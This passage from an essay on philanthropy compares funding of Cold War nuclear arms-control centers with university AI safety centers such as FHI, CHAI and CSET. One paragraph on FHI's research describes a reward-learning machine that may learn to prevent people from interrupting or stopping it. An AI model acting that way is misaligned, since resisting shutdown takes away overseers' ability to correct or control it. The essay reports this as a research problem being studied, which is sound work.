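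NonProfit PRO's *MacArthur Foundation Commits $68 Million to Support Regional Cooperation* credits MacArthur's support for unofficial US-Soviet talks with helping to bring about the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions. That is possible, but many steps came between the talks and the treaty. In 1988 the two governments ran a joint experiment in which each measured an explosion at the other's test site. The private project had shown that such access was possible, but the governments also wanted to advance their own negotiations. The treaty came only in 1996, after the Soviet collapse and an American moratorium on testing. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

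The warship measurements are even harder to link to a change in policy. The START treaty of 1991 left sea-launched cruise missiles outside its main limits. Later that year President Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships without waiting for an inspection system. The scientists added to knowledge about verification, and MacArthur contributed to their work, but the evidence does not support crediting them with either policy.

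### Physicists against the Strategic Defense Initiative

When President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles in March 1983, many physicists doubted that it could work. A laser in orbit would need far more power than anyone had achieved, and the Soviet Union could use cheap decoys or attack the satellites.

People at university centers responded quickly. In April 1984 Carter, then at MIT, concluded in a paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that a near-perfect defense was too unlikely to serve as a basis for policy. The same year, Stanford's center published an assessment by the physicist Sidney Drell, the former arms control official Philip Farley and David Holloway, a specialist on the Soviet military. Drell could judge whether the weapons would work, Farley whether testing them would break a treaty, and Holloway how Moscow might respond. A center is well placed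 to bring together people with such different expertise. But MacArthur did not announce its first grants until January 1985, so they can't be credited with either work.

The technical criticism did not depend on the centers either. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, published its own analysis in 1984 with help from eminent physicists such as Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional association, found that at least another decade of research was needed to learn whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles. The panel's members had access to secret data, and some worked in industry or at government laboratories, so they were hard to dismiss as campaigners.

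In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a campaign asking scientists to pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. Within about a year, several thousand scientists had signed, including more than half the faculty of the leading physics departments. A center could hardly have run this campaign, since its fellows disagreed about policy and it needed to maintain contact with the Pentagon. The campaign also needed little money. MacArthur supported arms control programs at both universities, but the organizers worked in physics departments, and the grant records do not show that the foundation paid for the pledge.

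The closest link in those records is Cornell's $3,500 survey of scientists in 1986. A survey could add to the pledge because it also includes people who support the program or have no strong opinion. The survey was useful and inexpensive, but it was a small contribution to a debate that was already three years old.

The critics did not stop the program. Congress regularly gave it less than Reagan requested, but the program's budget more than doubled between fiscal years 1985 and 1987. Plenty of other scientists took the money that the signers refused. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the program and focused it mainly on defenses against shorter-range missiles. The physicists gave skeptical members of Congress good arguments, but the budget deficit, the treaty limiting missile defenses and the end of the Soviet Union would have held the program back anyway.

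Stanford's assessment appeared less than two years after Reagan's speech, and Carter briefed the senators three months after the Soviet coup. Neither team could have worked so quickly if it had needed to find a donor and recruit scholars first. Ford deserves much of the credit, because it had funded arms control research at both universities since the 1970s.

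## What became of the centers when funding changed

When the Cold War ended, many of the donors who had paid for security research lost interest in it.

### Fewer donors after the Cold War

The Ford Foundation turned toward social justice and education in the United States. The Pew Charitable Trusts also moved to domestic subjects, and the Joyce Mertz-Gilmore Foundation narrowed its peace program to the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Pasic cites Mary Lord, a long-time analyst of international grants, who found that foundations gave less for peace and security after the Cold War even though their total giving rose.

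MacArthur kept funding security work but broadened the subjects it covered. In the late 1990s it merged six program areas into two, one called Global Security and Sustainability. The $27.5 million that Devon Gaffney Cross reported for 1997 probably covers this wider range, so it doesn't show that the security centers were doing well. Cornell's Peace Studies Program, for example, won MacArthur money for work on ethnic conflict but later lost the foundation's general support.

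Several donors then got into difficulty at once. According to Physics Today's *MacArthur Pumps Funds Into Science Policy Positions* (2003), the fall in technology stocks cut the assets of many foundations, and the W. Alton Jones and Merck foundations both left international security in the autumn of 2001. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which depended on AOL Time Warner stock, lost millions of dollars and stopped considering unsolicited proposals. Walt had argued ten years earlier that having many donors kept any one outlook from dominating the field. It gives a center less protection against a falling stock market or a change in foundations' interests, because these affect most donors together.

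A center can prepare for such a period in three main ways. It can raise an endowment and spend the income from investing it, get its university to promise money every year, or find a donor to pay for a faculty post at first, on condition that the university keeps it afterward.

### Ford's endowments at Harvard and Cornell

Ford endowed Harvard's center in the 1970s, and in 1997 the Belfer family endowed it again and gave it their name. The center hosted more than 400 research fellows in its first quarter century. It's hard to know how much of this to credit to Ford's endowment, because Harvard is better than almost any other university at finding rich donors. Cornell is a more informative case.

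The chemist Franklin Long had founded Cornell's Peace Studies Program in 1970, and by 1978 Ford's first five-year grant was running out. Ford offered $500,000 for a fund that would support the program for ten years and would serve as a permanent endowment from 1988. In return, Cornell had to do two things:

- add $250,000 to the fund, for a total of $750,000
- give the program a further sum every year on top of the fund's income, starting at $30,000 and rising with the university's operating budget

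Cornell's president, Frank Rhodes, accepted. He also told McGeorge Bundy, who still ran Ford, that Cornell would look for more endowment to try to protect the fund's yearly income from inflation.

If the fund paid out 4 or 5 percent a year, it produced $30,000 to $37,500. Cornell's $30,000 a year would then have nearly doubled the program's secure income, bringing it to between $60,000 and $67,500, fairly close to the $80,000 a year that Ford had been paying.

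Cornell put its $250,000 into the fund but never paid the yearly sum. Judith Reppy, a scholar in the program, discovered the commitment, and in October 1983 a Cornell vice president, Robert Barker, wrote a memorandum about it. He warned that the university might also be "delinquent" on Rhodes's promise, because it had not looked for more endowment. Members of the program have repeatedly tried and failed to get the administration to acknowledge what it owed, most recently in 2016. The university's center for international studies has provided some office space and administrative help, though less over time.

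Adjusted for inflation, $30,000 in 1978 equals nearly $150,000 in 2025. At that rate, the payments Cornell has failed to make to the program total more than $6 million in today's money. The true figure is probably higher, because university budgets have grown faster than inflation. Most of this history comes from people in the program, who have an interest in the money, and Cornell's administrators might read the terms differently. But Barker was an administrator and had no reason to exaggerate his university's debts.

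Ford had little power to enforce the agreement once it had paid. It could have asked for its $500,000 back, but Bundy left in 1979, the foundation's interests changed, and the staff who remembered the terms moved on. Ford could have paid in installments and released each one only after Cornell paid its share. It could also have asked Cornell for more capital at the start, since contributing capital was the part of the bargain that Cornell kept. Another $600,000 to $750,000 in the fund would have produced the missing $30,000 a year, though Cornell might have refused to put in that much.

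The endowment lasted, and the program, now named after Reppy, still runs the weekly seminar that Ford's first grant supported. But the endowment was too small for the program to do without other donors. In 2015 Reppy and her colleague Catherine Kelleher asked MacArthur for funding to continue a project on a world without nuclear weapons. MacArthur's staff told them to change the subject from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers", and they did.

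### Faculty posts that universities agreed to keep

A tenured professor is much harder to drop than a yearly payment, so in 2002 and 2003 MacArthur offered universities three-year grants, partly to create posts for young physicists who analyzed nuclear weapons policy. It expected the universities to pay for the posts afterward. These physicists had little chance of a permanent job otherwise, because physics departments did not regard such analysis as physics. Frank von Hippel, a physicist and arms control specialist at Princeton, told Physics Today that he knew of no new American faculty appointment in science and security since the end of the Cold War.

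The MacArthur Foundation announced that the grants would help create ten tenured posts at nine universities. Physics Today counted five, one each at Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Georgia Tech, Illinois and Princeton, and reported that the universities had agreed to keep them even if MacArthur's money stopped. The two accounts also differ on some of the grants. For Princeton, MacArthur reported $1.95 million and mentioned two new posts, while Physics Today reported $1.35 million.

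Many of the universities used the money for positions they already had. MacArthur had agreed to some of this, since its $946,000 to Harvard was explicitly for continuing six existing fellowships. But a grant for an existing post may only free the university's own funds for something else, as with the 1985 money for Harvard's journal. A donor who wants new posts has to check who held each job before the grant, and a general promise to strengthen a subject makes this difficult.

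With its provost's support, Cornell created a new post shared by the Peace Studies Program and the Department of Science and Technology Studies. Cornell had ignored Ford's terms but followed MacArthur's, most likely because a senior official wanted the post and an academic department stood to gain from it. By contrast, no one outside the small Peace Studies Program had much reason to want Cornell to pay the $30,000.

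A funded post supports research on a subject only while its holder works on it. When a weapons physicist leaves, the university may hire someone who studies climate instead. An endowed chair reduces this risk because its terms can specify the subject. The Stanton Foundation gave MIT $5 million for a chair in nuclear security, according to MIT News. At a payout of 4 or 5 percent, that provides $200,000 to $250,000 a year, roughly the cost of one professor. Endowing a chair is an expensive way to support one person, but MIT doesn't have to raise the money again every three years.

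### MacArthur's exit

In 2015 MacArthur made nuclear weapons one of its "Big Bets", large programs with a fixed goal and a time limit. It wanted the system of treaties and institutions that restrains nuclear weapons to be more stable by 2025. By 2030 it wanted broad commitment among countries to an agreement to end production of the materials used in weapons and eliminate the stockpiles. MacArthur hired the evaluation firm ORS Impact to assess its progress and published the results in 2021. The evaluation covered 228 grants worth $100.8 million.

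ORS found that the grantees had developed credible policy proposals and helped sustain unofficial talks between rival countries. But the number of nuclear weapons in the world had barely changed, and the system was considerably weaker than in 2015, partly because of the Trump administration's policies. ORS concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" from the work to the foundation's goals.

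This judgment of the goals is sound, and no group of scholars and advocates could have been expected to achieve them in that time. It is much weaker evidence of whether the centers were useful, and MacArthur warned readers not to treat it as an assessment of grantees or the wider field. The Big Bet had a definite target, unlike the 1984 program. When MacArthur judged that the Big Bet would miss that target, centers the foundation had supported for decades lost its funding.

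The evaluation was probably not the only reason. The foundation had a new president, and its lead nuclear program officer had left for another foundation, so by mid-2020 the program had no strong advocate inside MacArthur. Cornell had similarly lost its advocate at Ford when Bundy left.

In early 2021, MacArthur announced that it planned to end its nuclear grants in 2023, after about $30 million in final awards. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater describe giving the news to long-time partners as "extraordinarily difficult". One of the final awards was a $1 million endowment at Stanford that supports one fellow every two years, compared with up to four a year under a 2018 MacArthur grant.

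In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, Toma (2022) estimated that private donors gave about $47 million a year for nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, planned to give about $10 million a year, which would replace all but about $5 million of MacArthur's share. Toma, who ran an association of peace and security funders, still expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". A new donor may not support the same people, and some organizations had few major donors besides MacArthur.

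ORS and MacArthur followed ten organizations that received flexible final grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half found at least some replacement money, though most still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees in another part of the program observed that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave. If that pattern is general, a funder's abrupt exit can undo the most recent field-building first. The recipients of flexible grants named in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* include a think tank and a magazine, so the experience of this group may be a poor guide to that of university centers.

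MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should make a concrete plan for its exit when it starts a program. The Hewlett Foundation's experience suggests the same lesson. Hewlett ran a nuclear program from 2008 to 2014 that it always meant to be temporary, but ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) records that it had not set an exit date when it began.

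### Who pays for the centers now

For a while, the Stanton Foundation was the most important new source of money for the leading centers. Its fellowships supported young scholars for a year at institutions including the Harvard, Stanford and MIT centers. It also gave MIT $45 million to establish a Center for Nuclear Security Policy, which opened in 2024 (Dizikes, *Enabled by a significant gift, MIT's Security Studies Program launches the Center*). The whole gift, if invested, would yield about $2 million a year. MacArthur's 1988 fellowship grant gave MIT $200,000 a year, or a little over $500,000 in today's money.

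Then the Stanton Foundation closed too. In late 2025, according to the MIT Security Studies Program, the new center brought the 13 current fellows and their predecessors together in Washington to mark the foundation's "sunset" and 15 years of the fellowships. MIT keeps its center and chair, but the other institutions have lost a regular source of fellows.

Government funding proved no more secure than foundation funding. The Pentagon's Minerva program had funded university social science research on security since 2008, usually with $15–20 million a year, and in 2024 it announced $46.8 million in grants. The Trump administration ended the program in 2025. *The Future of Security Studies* (Peach and Poulin, 2026) reports that the government has since restored some research grants, and that a new group of funders, the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, awarded $5.4 million to 12 projects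 chosen from 500 applicants. This 2.4 percent success rate is less than half the rate in MacArthur's last research and writing competition.

The four centers with the clearest records have all survived, with quite different sources of funding. The table leaves out ordinary university support and other gifts, which Stanford's center in particular probably has.

| Center | Lasting money | Support that has ended |
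|---|---|---|
| Harvard's Belfer Center | Ford's endowment and the Belfer family's | MacArthur grants, Stanton fellowships |
| MIT's Security Studies Program | Stanton's $5 million chair and $45 million gift | MacArthur grants, Stanton fellowships |
| Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation | MacArthur's $1 million fellowship endowment | larger MacArthur fellowship grants, Stanton fellowships |
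| Cornell's Reppy Institute | the $750,000 fund of 1978 and a faculty post | MacArthur grants |

Harvard can also still apply to Carnegie Corporation of New York, whose recent list of nuclear grants includes $600,000 for Harvard. The consortium of Minnesota, Wisconsin and Stanford got its last recorded renewal in 2000. Three of the four surviving programs belong to universities that could have found donors for most programs, so these four can't show how long a typical MacArthur-funded program lasts.

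Some centers also had to decide whose money to accept. Between 2015 and 2019, foundations set up by Charles and David Koch, whose wealth came largely from oil and other heavy industry, spent about $25 million on university centers for international security. Harvard and MIT accepted $3.7 million in 2017. Steven Miller, who directs the security program at Harvard's center, argued that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars. Cornell's institute decided not to seek a Koch grant because of how the brothers had made their money and their main foundation's reputation for attaching political conditions. Cornell's institute was poorer than the Harvard and MIT centers, so an endowment does not by itself make a center more selective.

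### Survival and usefulness

A center can survive for decades while losing the expertise that its founders wanted to preserve. In 2003 Cornell's program had an endowment, a staff and a seminar, yet Reppy told Physics Today, "We haven't got a single PhD candidate studying nuclear weapons." According to Peach and Poulin, the whole field had this problem. Many scholars understood nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but by the early 2000s students and universities had turned to terrorism, and there are now too few experts as nuclear weapons become central to world politics again. The leading centers existed throughout this period and may have slowed the loss, but they did not prevent it.

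Donors can also keep an organization going for bad reasons. Toma, who had once closed an organization herself, wrote that funders become attached to favorite grantees and keep them on "philanthropic life-support", with enough money to exist but too little to do much. A donor who counts surviving centers would record each such grantee as a success.

The best argument for durable centers is that nobody knows when their expertise will be needed. Ford endowed Harvard's center in 1977, and the center's most famous work came fourteen years later, so an evaluation in 1987 would have missed it. A former MacArthur officer helped make $50 million in grants between 2002 and 2006, then spent years trying to find out what they had achieved. The officer's article, *Foundations Can Play a Role in International Peace and Security* (American Diplomacy, 2010), concludes that foundations can matter if they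 are patient, and that the people they support matter as much as the projects, because a small group of experts enters government with each new president.

MIT's new center fits this argument. Its first director, Vipin Narang, holds the Stanton chair and had just spent two and a half years at the Pentagon, according to MIT News' *MIT Security Studies Program launches nuclear security policy center*. It has since hired Matthew Sharp, a physicist who had worked on arms control at the State Department for almost fifteen years. A center that can employ such people between government jobs keeps their knowledge available to students and later administrations. The center's budget doesn't show whether governments then make better decisions.

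## What university AI safety centers have done so far

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford closed on April 16, 2024, after losing the support of the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. In 2018 FHI had received £13.3 million from what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history, and a large part of that money was still unspent when it closed. The nuclear centers, by contrast, mostly had to worry about losing their donors.

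Two younger centers also have a useful record. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley does technical research, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University advises governments on policy. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives the figures for FHI, where Sandberg was a researcher. The figures for CHAI and CSET come from their funder and from CSET itself.

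| Center | Founding money | Later grants from Open Philanthropy | Staff | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI, Oxford | £1.3 million from James Martin, 2006–12 | £1.6 million (2017), £13.3 million (2018) | about 40 at its peak | closed in April 2024 |
| CHAI, Berkeley | $5.6 million over five years (2016) | $12.0 million over five years (2021) | eight professors at its launch, four of them at Berkeley | second grant due to end around January 2026 |
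| CSET, Georgetown | $55 million over five years (2019) | $42 million (2021) | more than 50 full-time in 2021 | interim director in September 2025 |

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, also made the founding grants to CHAI and CSET. It gave the three centers roughly $135 million, more than 70 percent of it to CSET. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had worked at FHI. Because the three centers shared a donor and some of their staff, they can't count as separate tests of the idea.

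### FHI's nineteen years

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, with an initial term of three years, to study the long-term prospects of humanity. In its early years it had three paid researchers besides Bostrom and little money it could spend freely, so it also worked on a European Union project about the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory.

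Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. But Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this work may have done more to satisfy grants than to advance the institute's purpose. One member later complained that the need for academic funding had led FHI to write less relevant papers, which private donors might then hold against it.

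Its best-known work, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, began as a chapter on AI in a book about existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom started that book in 2009, but the chapter kept growing until it became a separate book, a bestseller in 2014. A funder who had held him to the original plan would probably have got less for its money, which is a good argument for core support.

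FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its researchers studied how to interrupt a machine that learns from rewards. If interruptions reduce the machine's reward, it may learn to prevent people from stopping it, so the training has to keep interruptions from affecting what it learns. FHI researchers also modeled a race between teams building powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking less care. Every team has a stronger reason to take less care if the winner takes everything. FHI also ran some of the earliest systematic surveys of AI experts, though Sandberg says they mainly showed how little the experts agreed on.

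From 2017, Allan Dafoe led a program on AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The program produced a study on the lessons of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

The UK Parliament invited at least eight FHI researchers to speak, and the prime minister quoted Toby Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, at the United Nations. These events are easy to verify, and they show that FHI had access to policymakers, but they don't show that it changed a policy. Some of FHI's claims about itself are less reliable. Sandberg writes that a 2021 paper on measures against COVID-19 became one of the ten most widely referenced in the history of *Science*. That is hard to believe if he means citations by other scholars, since the journal's most cited papers have tens of thousands.

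The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) made the largest claim, about the whole field. Its closing statement said that leading AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized academic centers now pursue topics that once barely survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department". The timing is better evidence of influence for FHI than for MacArthur, because FHI was holding conferences on AI risk in 2011, when few other institutions took the subject seriously, while MacArthur entered security studies about ten years into a revival. But rapid progress in AI would have drawn people to the subject eventually. Sandberg also says that others were early to many of FHI's topics, and that associates outside the institute did much of the work of building the fields.

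### The conflict with the faculty

FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy clashed over hiring and administration. Sandberg reports that after the funder and the university had approved one small grant, staff had to read and write 308 emails to get it paid into FHI's account. FHI also found it nearly impossible to hire senior people from outside philosophy, which was a serious handicap because it needed computer scientists and economists.

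In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. The governance program, by then FHI's largest team, left the university in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

Most of this account comes from FHI's side. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute*, a report on a philosophy news site, also attributes the closure to the faculty's decisions, but it quotes FHI's own statement and Sandberg for the details. The faculty may have had reasonable worries about a group that had grown to about 40 people and cared little for academic credentials. Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages,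 and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

FHI's later grants were as flexible as MacArthur's 1984 core support, but the faculty still controlled appointments, so FHI could not use the money to hire people. Before paying, a donor could ask for a written agreement on who controls hiring, though the university might still break it, as Cornell broke its promise to Ford.

### CHAI and the nonprofit that helps it

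Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, started the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016 with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. One of its planned topics was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value by observing what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, and the machine learns whatever behavior earns it. If the programmer leaves out something people care about, the machine may sacrifice it.

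People also make mistakes, which makes it harder to infer their values from their behavior. A machine that assumed everyone acts perfectly would conclude that a chess player who lost had wanted to lose. CHAI therefore planned to study how human inconsistency and limited reasoning affect what a machine can learn about values. It also planned to study how machines could learn values from text and video.

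There is unusually good evidence that a donor created this center. Open Philanthropy wrote in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) that it understood Russell would not announce such a center without substantial new money, and that it knew of no one else likely to provide it soon. Russell had applied for a large National Science Foundation grant, but those were very competitive. He already had about $2.1 million from other sources for his own and his students' research, so some of the work would have gone ahead anyway. Even so, the case for crediting the donor is much stronger here than for MacArthur's first grants to Stanford and Harvard, which already had centers.

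Open Philanthropy also gave a historical reason. It had not yet finished a study of field-building, but its impression so far was that new academic centers were "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts". This is weaker support than it seems, because unsuccessful efforts may have created centers just as often.

The funder recorded a forecast of a 50 percent chance that, within two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. MacArthur's grant records from the 1980s contain no forecasts. The funder's first grant to CHAI provided only $1.1 million a year, so CHAI needed other money to reach the spending target. Neither outcome could show a single 50 percent forecast to be badly wrong. The forecast also covered only spending and reputation, and a center could do well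 on both without making any AI system safer.

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI at more than twice the previous yearly rate. Good Ventures paid the grant, and its grant record, *UC Berkeley* (2021), says the money would expand research and student training. The renewal is evidence that a well-informed funder was satisfied, but it does not show how many researchers CHAI had trained or how many of them would have worked on AI safety anyway.

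Some of CHAI's support went through a separate nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017) describes a $403,890 grant to help BERI hire contractors and part-time staff to assist CHAI. According to Open Philanthropy, a later grant of $705,000 paid partly for machine learning researchers whom BERI employed to work with the center, and another of $1,126,160 let BERI set up a computing cluster for CHAI and hire a part-time administrator to run it.

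BERI also handles money for CHAI's interns. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* lists the grant as $500,000 over two years, but Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which copies the funder's descriptions, lists $1,050,000, updated in May 2025. With the updated figure, these four grants total about $3.3 million, nearly a fifth as much as CHAI's two main grants.

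The funder doesn't say why it used a nonprofit for these jobs, but the likely reason is that BERI could hire people and buy equipment faster than a public university could. If so, Berkeley had some of the same problems as Oxford, but CHAI found a way around them without leaving the university. The drawback is that the donor has to support a second organization.

Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, later went to lead AI safety work at Google DeepMind. She was already on Berkeley's faculty when CHAI began, so her career is weak evidence of what the center does for newcomers.

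### CSET and its $55 million

CSET began in 2019 with much more money than any center MacArthur funded. Adjusted for inflation, its founding grant was almost as large as MacArthur's entire first program, which was $25 million, or about $59 million in 2019 dollars. The grant gave CSET $11 million a year, while Stanford's center got $250,000 a year from MacArthur in 1985, or about $600,000 in 2019 dollars.

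Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* and the funder both put the founding grant at $55 million. Cairn Wiki, a reference site on AI safety, gives $15 million, but it is a weaker source than the other two.

Open Philanthropy thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority. A country with the best AI systems could still suffer an accident with them, and its lead could frighten a rival into acting rashly. One of Open Philanthropy's examples was a "use it or lose it" first strike, which nuclear strategists have worried about for decades. In such a strike, a state attacks because it fears it will lose the ability to attack if it waits.

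CSET's first team already had a great deal of government experience. Matheny had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. Other members came from the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, a founding member, had worked at Open Philanthropy itself and had studied the Chinese AI industry as an affiliate of Dafoe's governance group at Oxford. Like MIT's new nuclear center, CSET could employ people between government jobs. But it can't take much credit for training people who already had such careers when they arrived.

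Open Philanthropy was open about its worries that nobody yet knew enough about advanced AI to give useful advice, and that drawing officials' attention to AI might lead to harmful regulation. It also relied heavily on Matheny, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He did leave, for a post at the White House, but Open Philanthropy added $42 million in 2021. Either the center had become less dependent on him than the funder feared, or the funder was by then reluctant to abandon a large investment.

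CSET reported in 2021 that its staff had produced more than 120 reports and that it had helped to shape policy. The second claim is much harder to check, because someone would have to trace a particular decision back to the center, as Soskis did for the Nunn-Lugar law. The number of reports doesn't show whether officials read them, and a few good, well-timed reports could have more influence than a hundred others.

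CSET depends on money from outside Georgetown, and in 2021 it had enough to last through 2025, according to a separate report on CSET. Its funding since 2019 came to more than $100 million, including $97 million from the two largest Open Philanthropy grants. Smaller supporters included the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. Ford's endowment gave Harvard's center a permanent income, but a grant like CSET's pays for a large staff, and keeping that staff requires another grant of similar size when the first one ends. At a payout of 4 or 5 percent, a $55 million endowment would have produced $2.2 million to $2.75 million a year, enough to run a much smaller center indefinitely.

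### AI grants to Stanford's nuclear center

Open Philanthropy also funded Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, which MacArthur had supported since the 1980s. Longterm Wiki's *Center for International Security and Cooperation* records a $67,000 planning grant to explore projects on AI accidents when countries are competing over technology. A later grant of $365,361 paid for work on scenarios in which AI affects strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear powers see no advantage in attacking first. The second figure is uncertain because Longterm Wiki marks its own source check on the entry as failed.

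Stanford's center was well suited to both projects. Its scholars had spent decades studying how accidents and misread warnings could start a war, and they had experience working with physicists. MacArthur's long support had helped keep that expertise available, though the center had other donors too.

The two grants total about $432,000, less than 1 percent of what Open Philanthropy gave to start CSET. Open Philanthropy preferred to build a new center in Washington around people it already trusted, which probably suited its aim of advising the government. As a result, nuclear scholars, who knew from experience how such advice can fail, got only a small part of the money.

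### Other ways to pay for the work

Much AI safety work now happens outside university centers. The main alternatives are independent nonprofits, mentorship programs, government institutes, safety teams inside AI companies and direct grants to academics.

GovAI is the clearest example of a nonprofit replacing a university program, since many of the same people did similar work before and after they left Oxford. Sandberg says it has had "great success" since leaving, but he is a former colleague and hardly neutral. A nonprofit can hire a lawyer or an engineer without convincing a philosophy faculty. But it loses the university's name and easy access to students, and it has no faculty posts to protect its work when a donor leaves.

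In a mentorship program, a newcomer works under an experienced researcher, usually for a few months. MATS, which began in Berkeley, is a well-known example, and CHAI's internships are similar. Longterm Wiki also lists a $22,000 grant that paid one person at Stanford for four months to finish a project on the inner workings of neural networks. At that rate, the CHAI internship grant would cover about 24 placements a year, or fewer after BERI paid for software and computing.

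A few months is enough to find out whether someone is good at research, but probably not to learn a second discipline. In 2018, after finding that applicants for its jobs were too narrow, FHI started a longer program, the Research Scholars Programme, which paid promising young people to spend two years at the institute. That was about as long as the SSRC fellowships for scholars with doctorates. FHI otherwise relied on short contracts, and Sandberg estimates that it offered only about 30 percent of its hires an extension. The short contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people, but most of them soon had to find work elsewhere.

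Companies and governments can hire some of those people. Jan Leike worked on technical AI safety at FHI in 2016 and later led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Company researchers can work directly on the newest models, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute can test them before their public release. Researchers in both places are less free than those at a university center to choose their questions or criticize their employer. Donors also have little reason to fund a company's safety team when the company could do so itself.

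Funders can also support academics directly, without creating a new organization. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, gave FHI researchers $1.8 million in its first round of grants in 2015. It also gave $340,000 for Russell's research before CHAI existed. Such grants suit a professor who already has students and a laboratory, but they are less useful to someone with no interested colleagues in the department, a problem the SSRC tried to solve with conferences and workshops.

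Even counting the people each kind of organization employs is difficult. FHI's peak of 40 excludes its interns, summer fellows and visitors. CHAI's professors also do other research, and some of the people who work with the center are on BERI's payroll. Dafoe's team moved from a university to a nonprofit in 2021 but kept working on the same subject.

Comparing what they produce is even harder, because a company team may improve a method that its employer never publishes, while a policy center publishes nearly everything it can. Open Philanthropy has funded most of these arrangements and could at least have tracked both the interns CHAI accepted and those it narrowly rejected. Its grant pages for CHAI and BERI describe what the money was for but mention no plan to do this.

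### MacArthur's own AI grants

In 2025, two years after its nuclear program ended, MacArthur started a program called AI Opportunity. It did not intend this as a successor, since the foundation's *New Work* rules out reviving ended programs and says new ones will not directly extend existing work. According to the foundation's *AI Opportunity*, the program focuses on the economy and the workforce, especially young people in Chicago, and on how communities and nonprofits use AI. In early 2026, MacArthur was still working out the program's strategy and looking for a director.

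The foundation has nevertheless made some large grants. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight:

| Recipient | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $2 million | national security and AI |
| Brookings Institution | $2 million | advice to decision-makers |
| London School of Economics | $2 million | annual forum on AI and social science |
| New America | $1 million | international dialogue and geopolitics |
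| Pulitzer Center | $1 million | journalism about AI |
| Washington Center for Equitable Growth | $1 million | effects on the economy and jobs |
| Data & Society | $500,000 | public conversations about AI |
| Human Rights Data Analysis Group | $500,000 | AI tools for civil society |

The London School of Economics (LSE) is the only university among the grantees, and its grant is for an event rather than a center. According to LSE (2026), the money will establish a yearly forum, accompanied each time by a report on the state of the evidence. The first forum, scheduled for September 2026, will focus on AI's effect on work. Cosmina Dorobantu, one of the two professors in charge, called the forum a cornerstone of a new institute that LSE is building. So MacArthur may be helping a university center get started, though it isn't paying for fellows or graduate students as it did in the 1980s.

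Little of this money is for AI safety in the sense of preventing severe harm. The grants to AI Now, Brookings and New America come closest, and together make up half of the total. Brookings had also received money from MacArthur's early security program.

MacArthur made these grants alongside Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, including MacArthur and the Ford Foundation, that plans to spend more than $500 million over five years. In MacArthur's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, the foundation's president, John Palfrey, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them".

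Humanity AI's pooled fund announced its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organizations that received $500,000 each, and another $3 million for a project that will bring people together in libraries to discuss AI. None of the recipients is a university center. Several are advocacy groups, such as TechEquity and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a kind of organization that MacArthur mostly left out of its first security grants. The fund also set aside $10 million for an open call and promised to aim it at groups working on "AI and the public interest".

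## How far the conditions of 1984 hold for AI safety

University centers suited nuclear policy in the 1980s for reasons that had little to do with MacArthur. Scholars could learn a good deal about the weapons without working for the people who built them, most of the officials who needed advice were in two capitals, and a student could usually finish a doctorate before the subject changed completely. AI safety differs in all three respects, though some of the differences make an independent center more useful.

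### What outsiders can study

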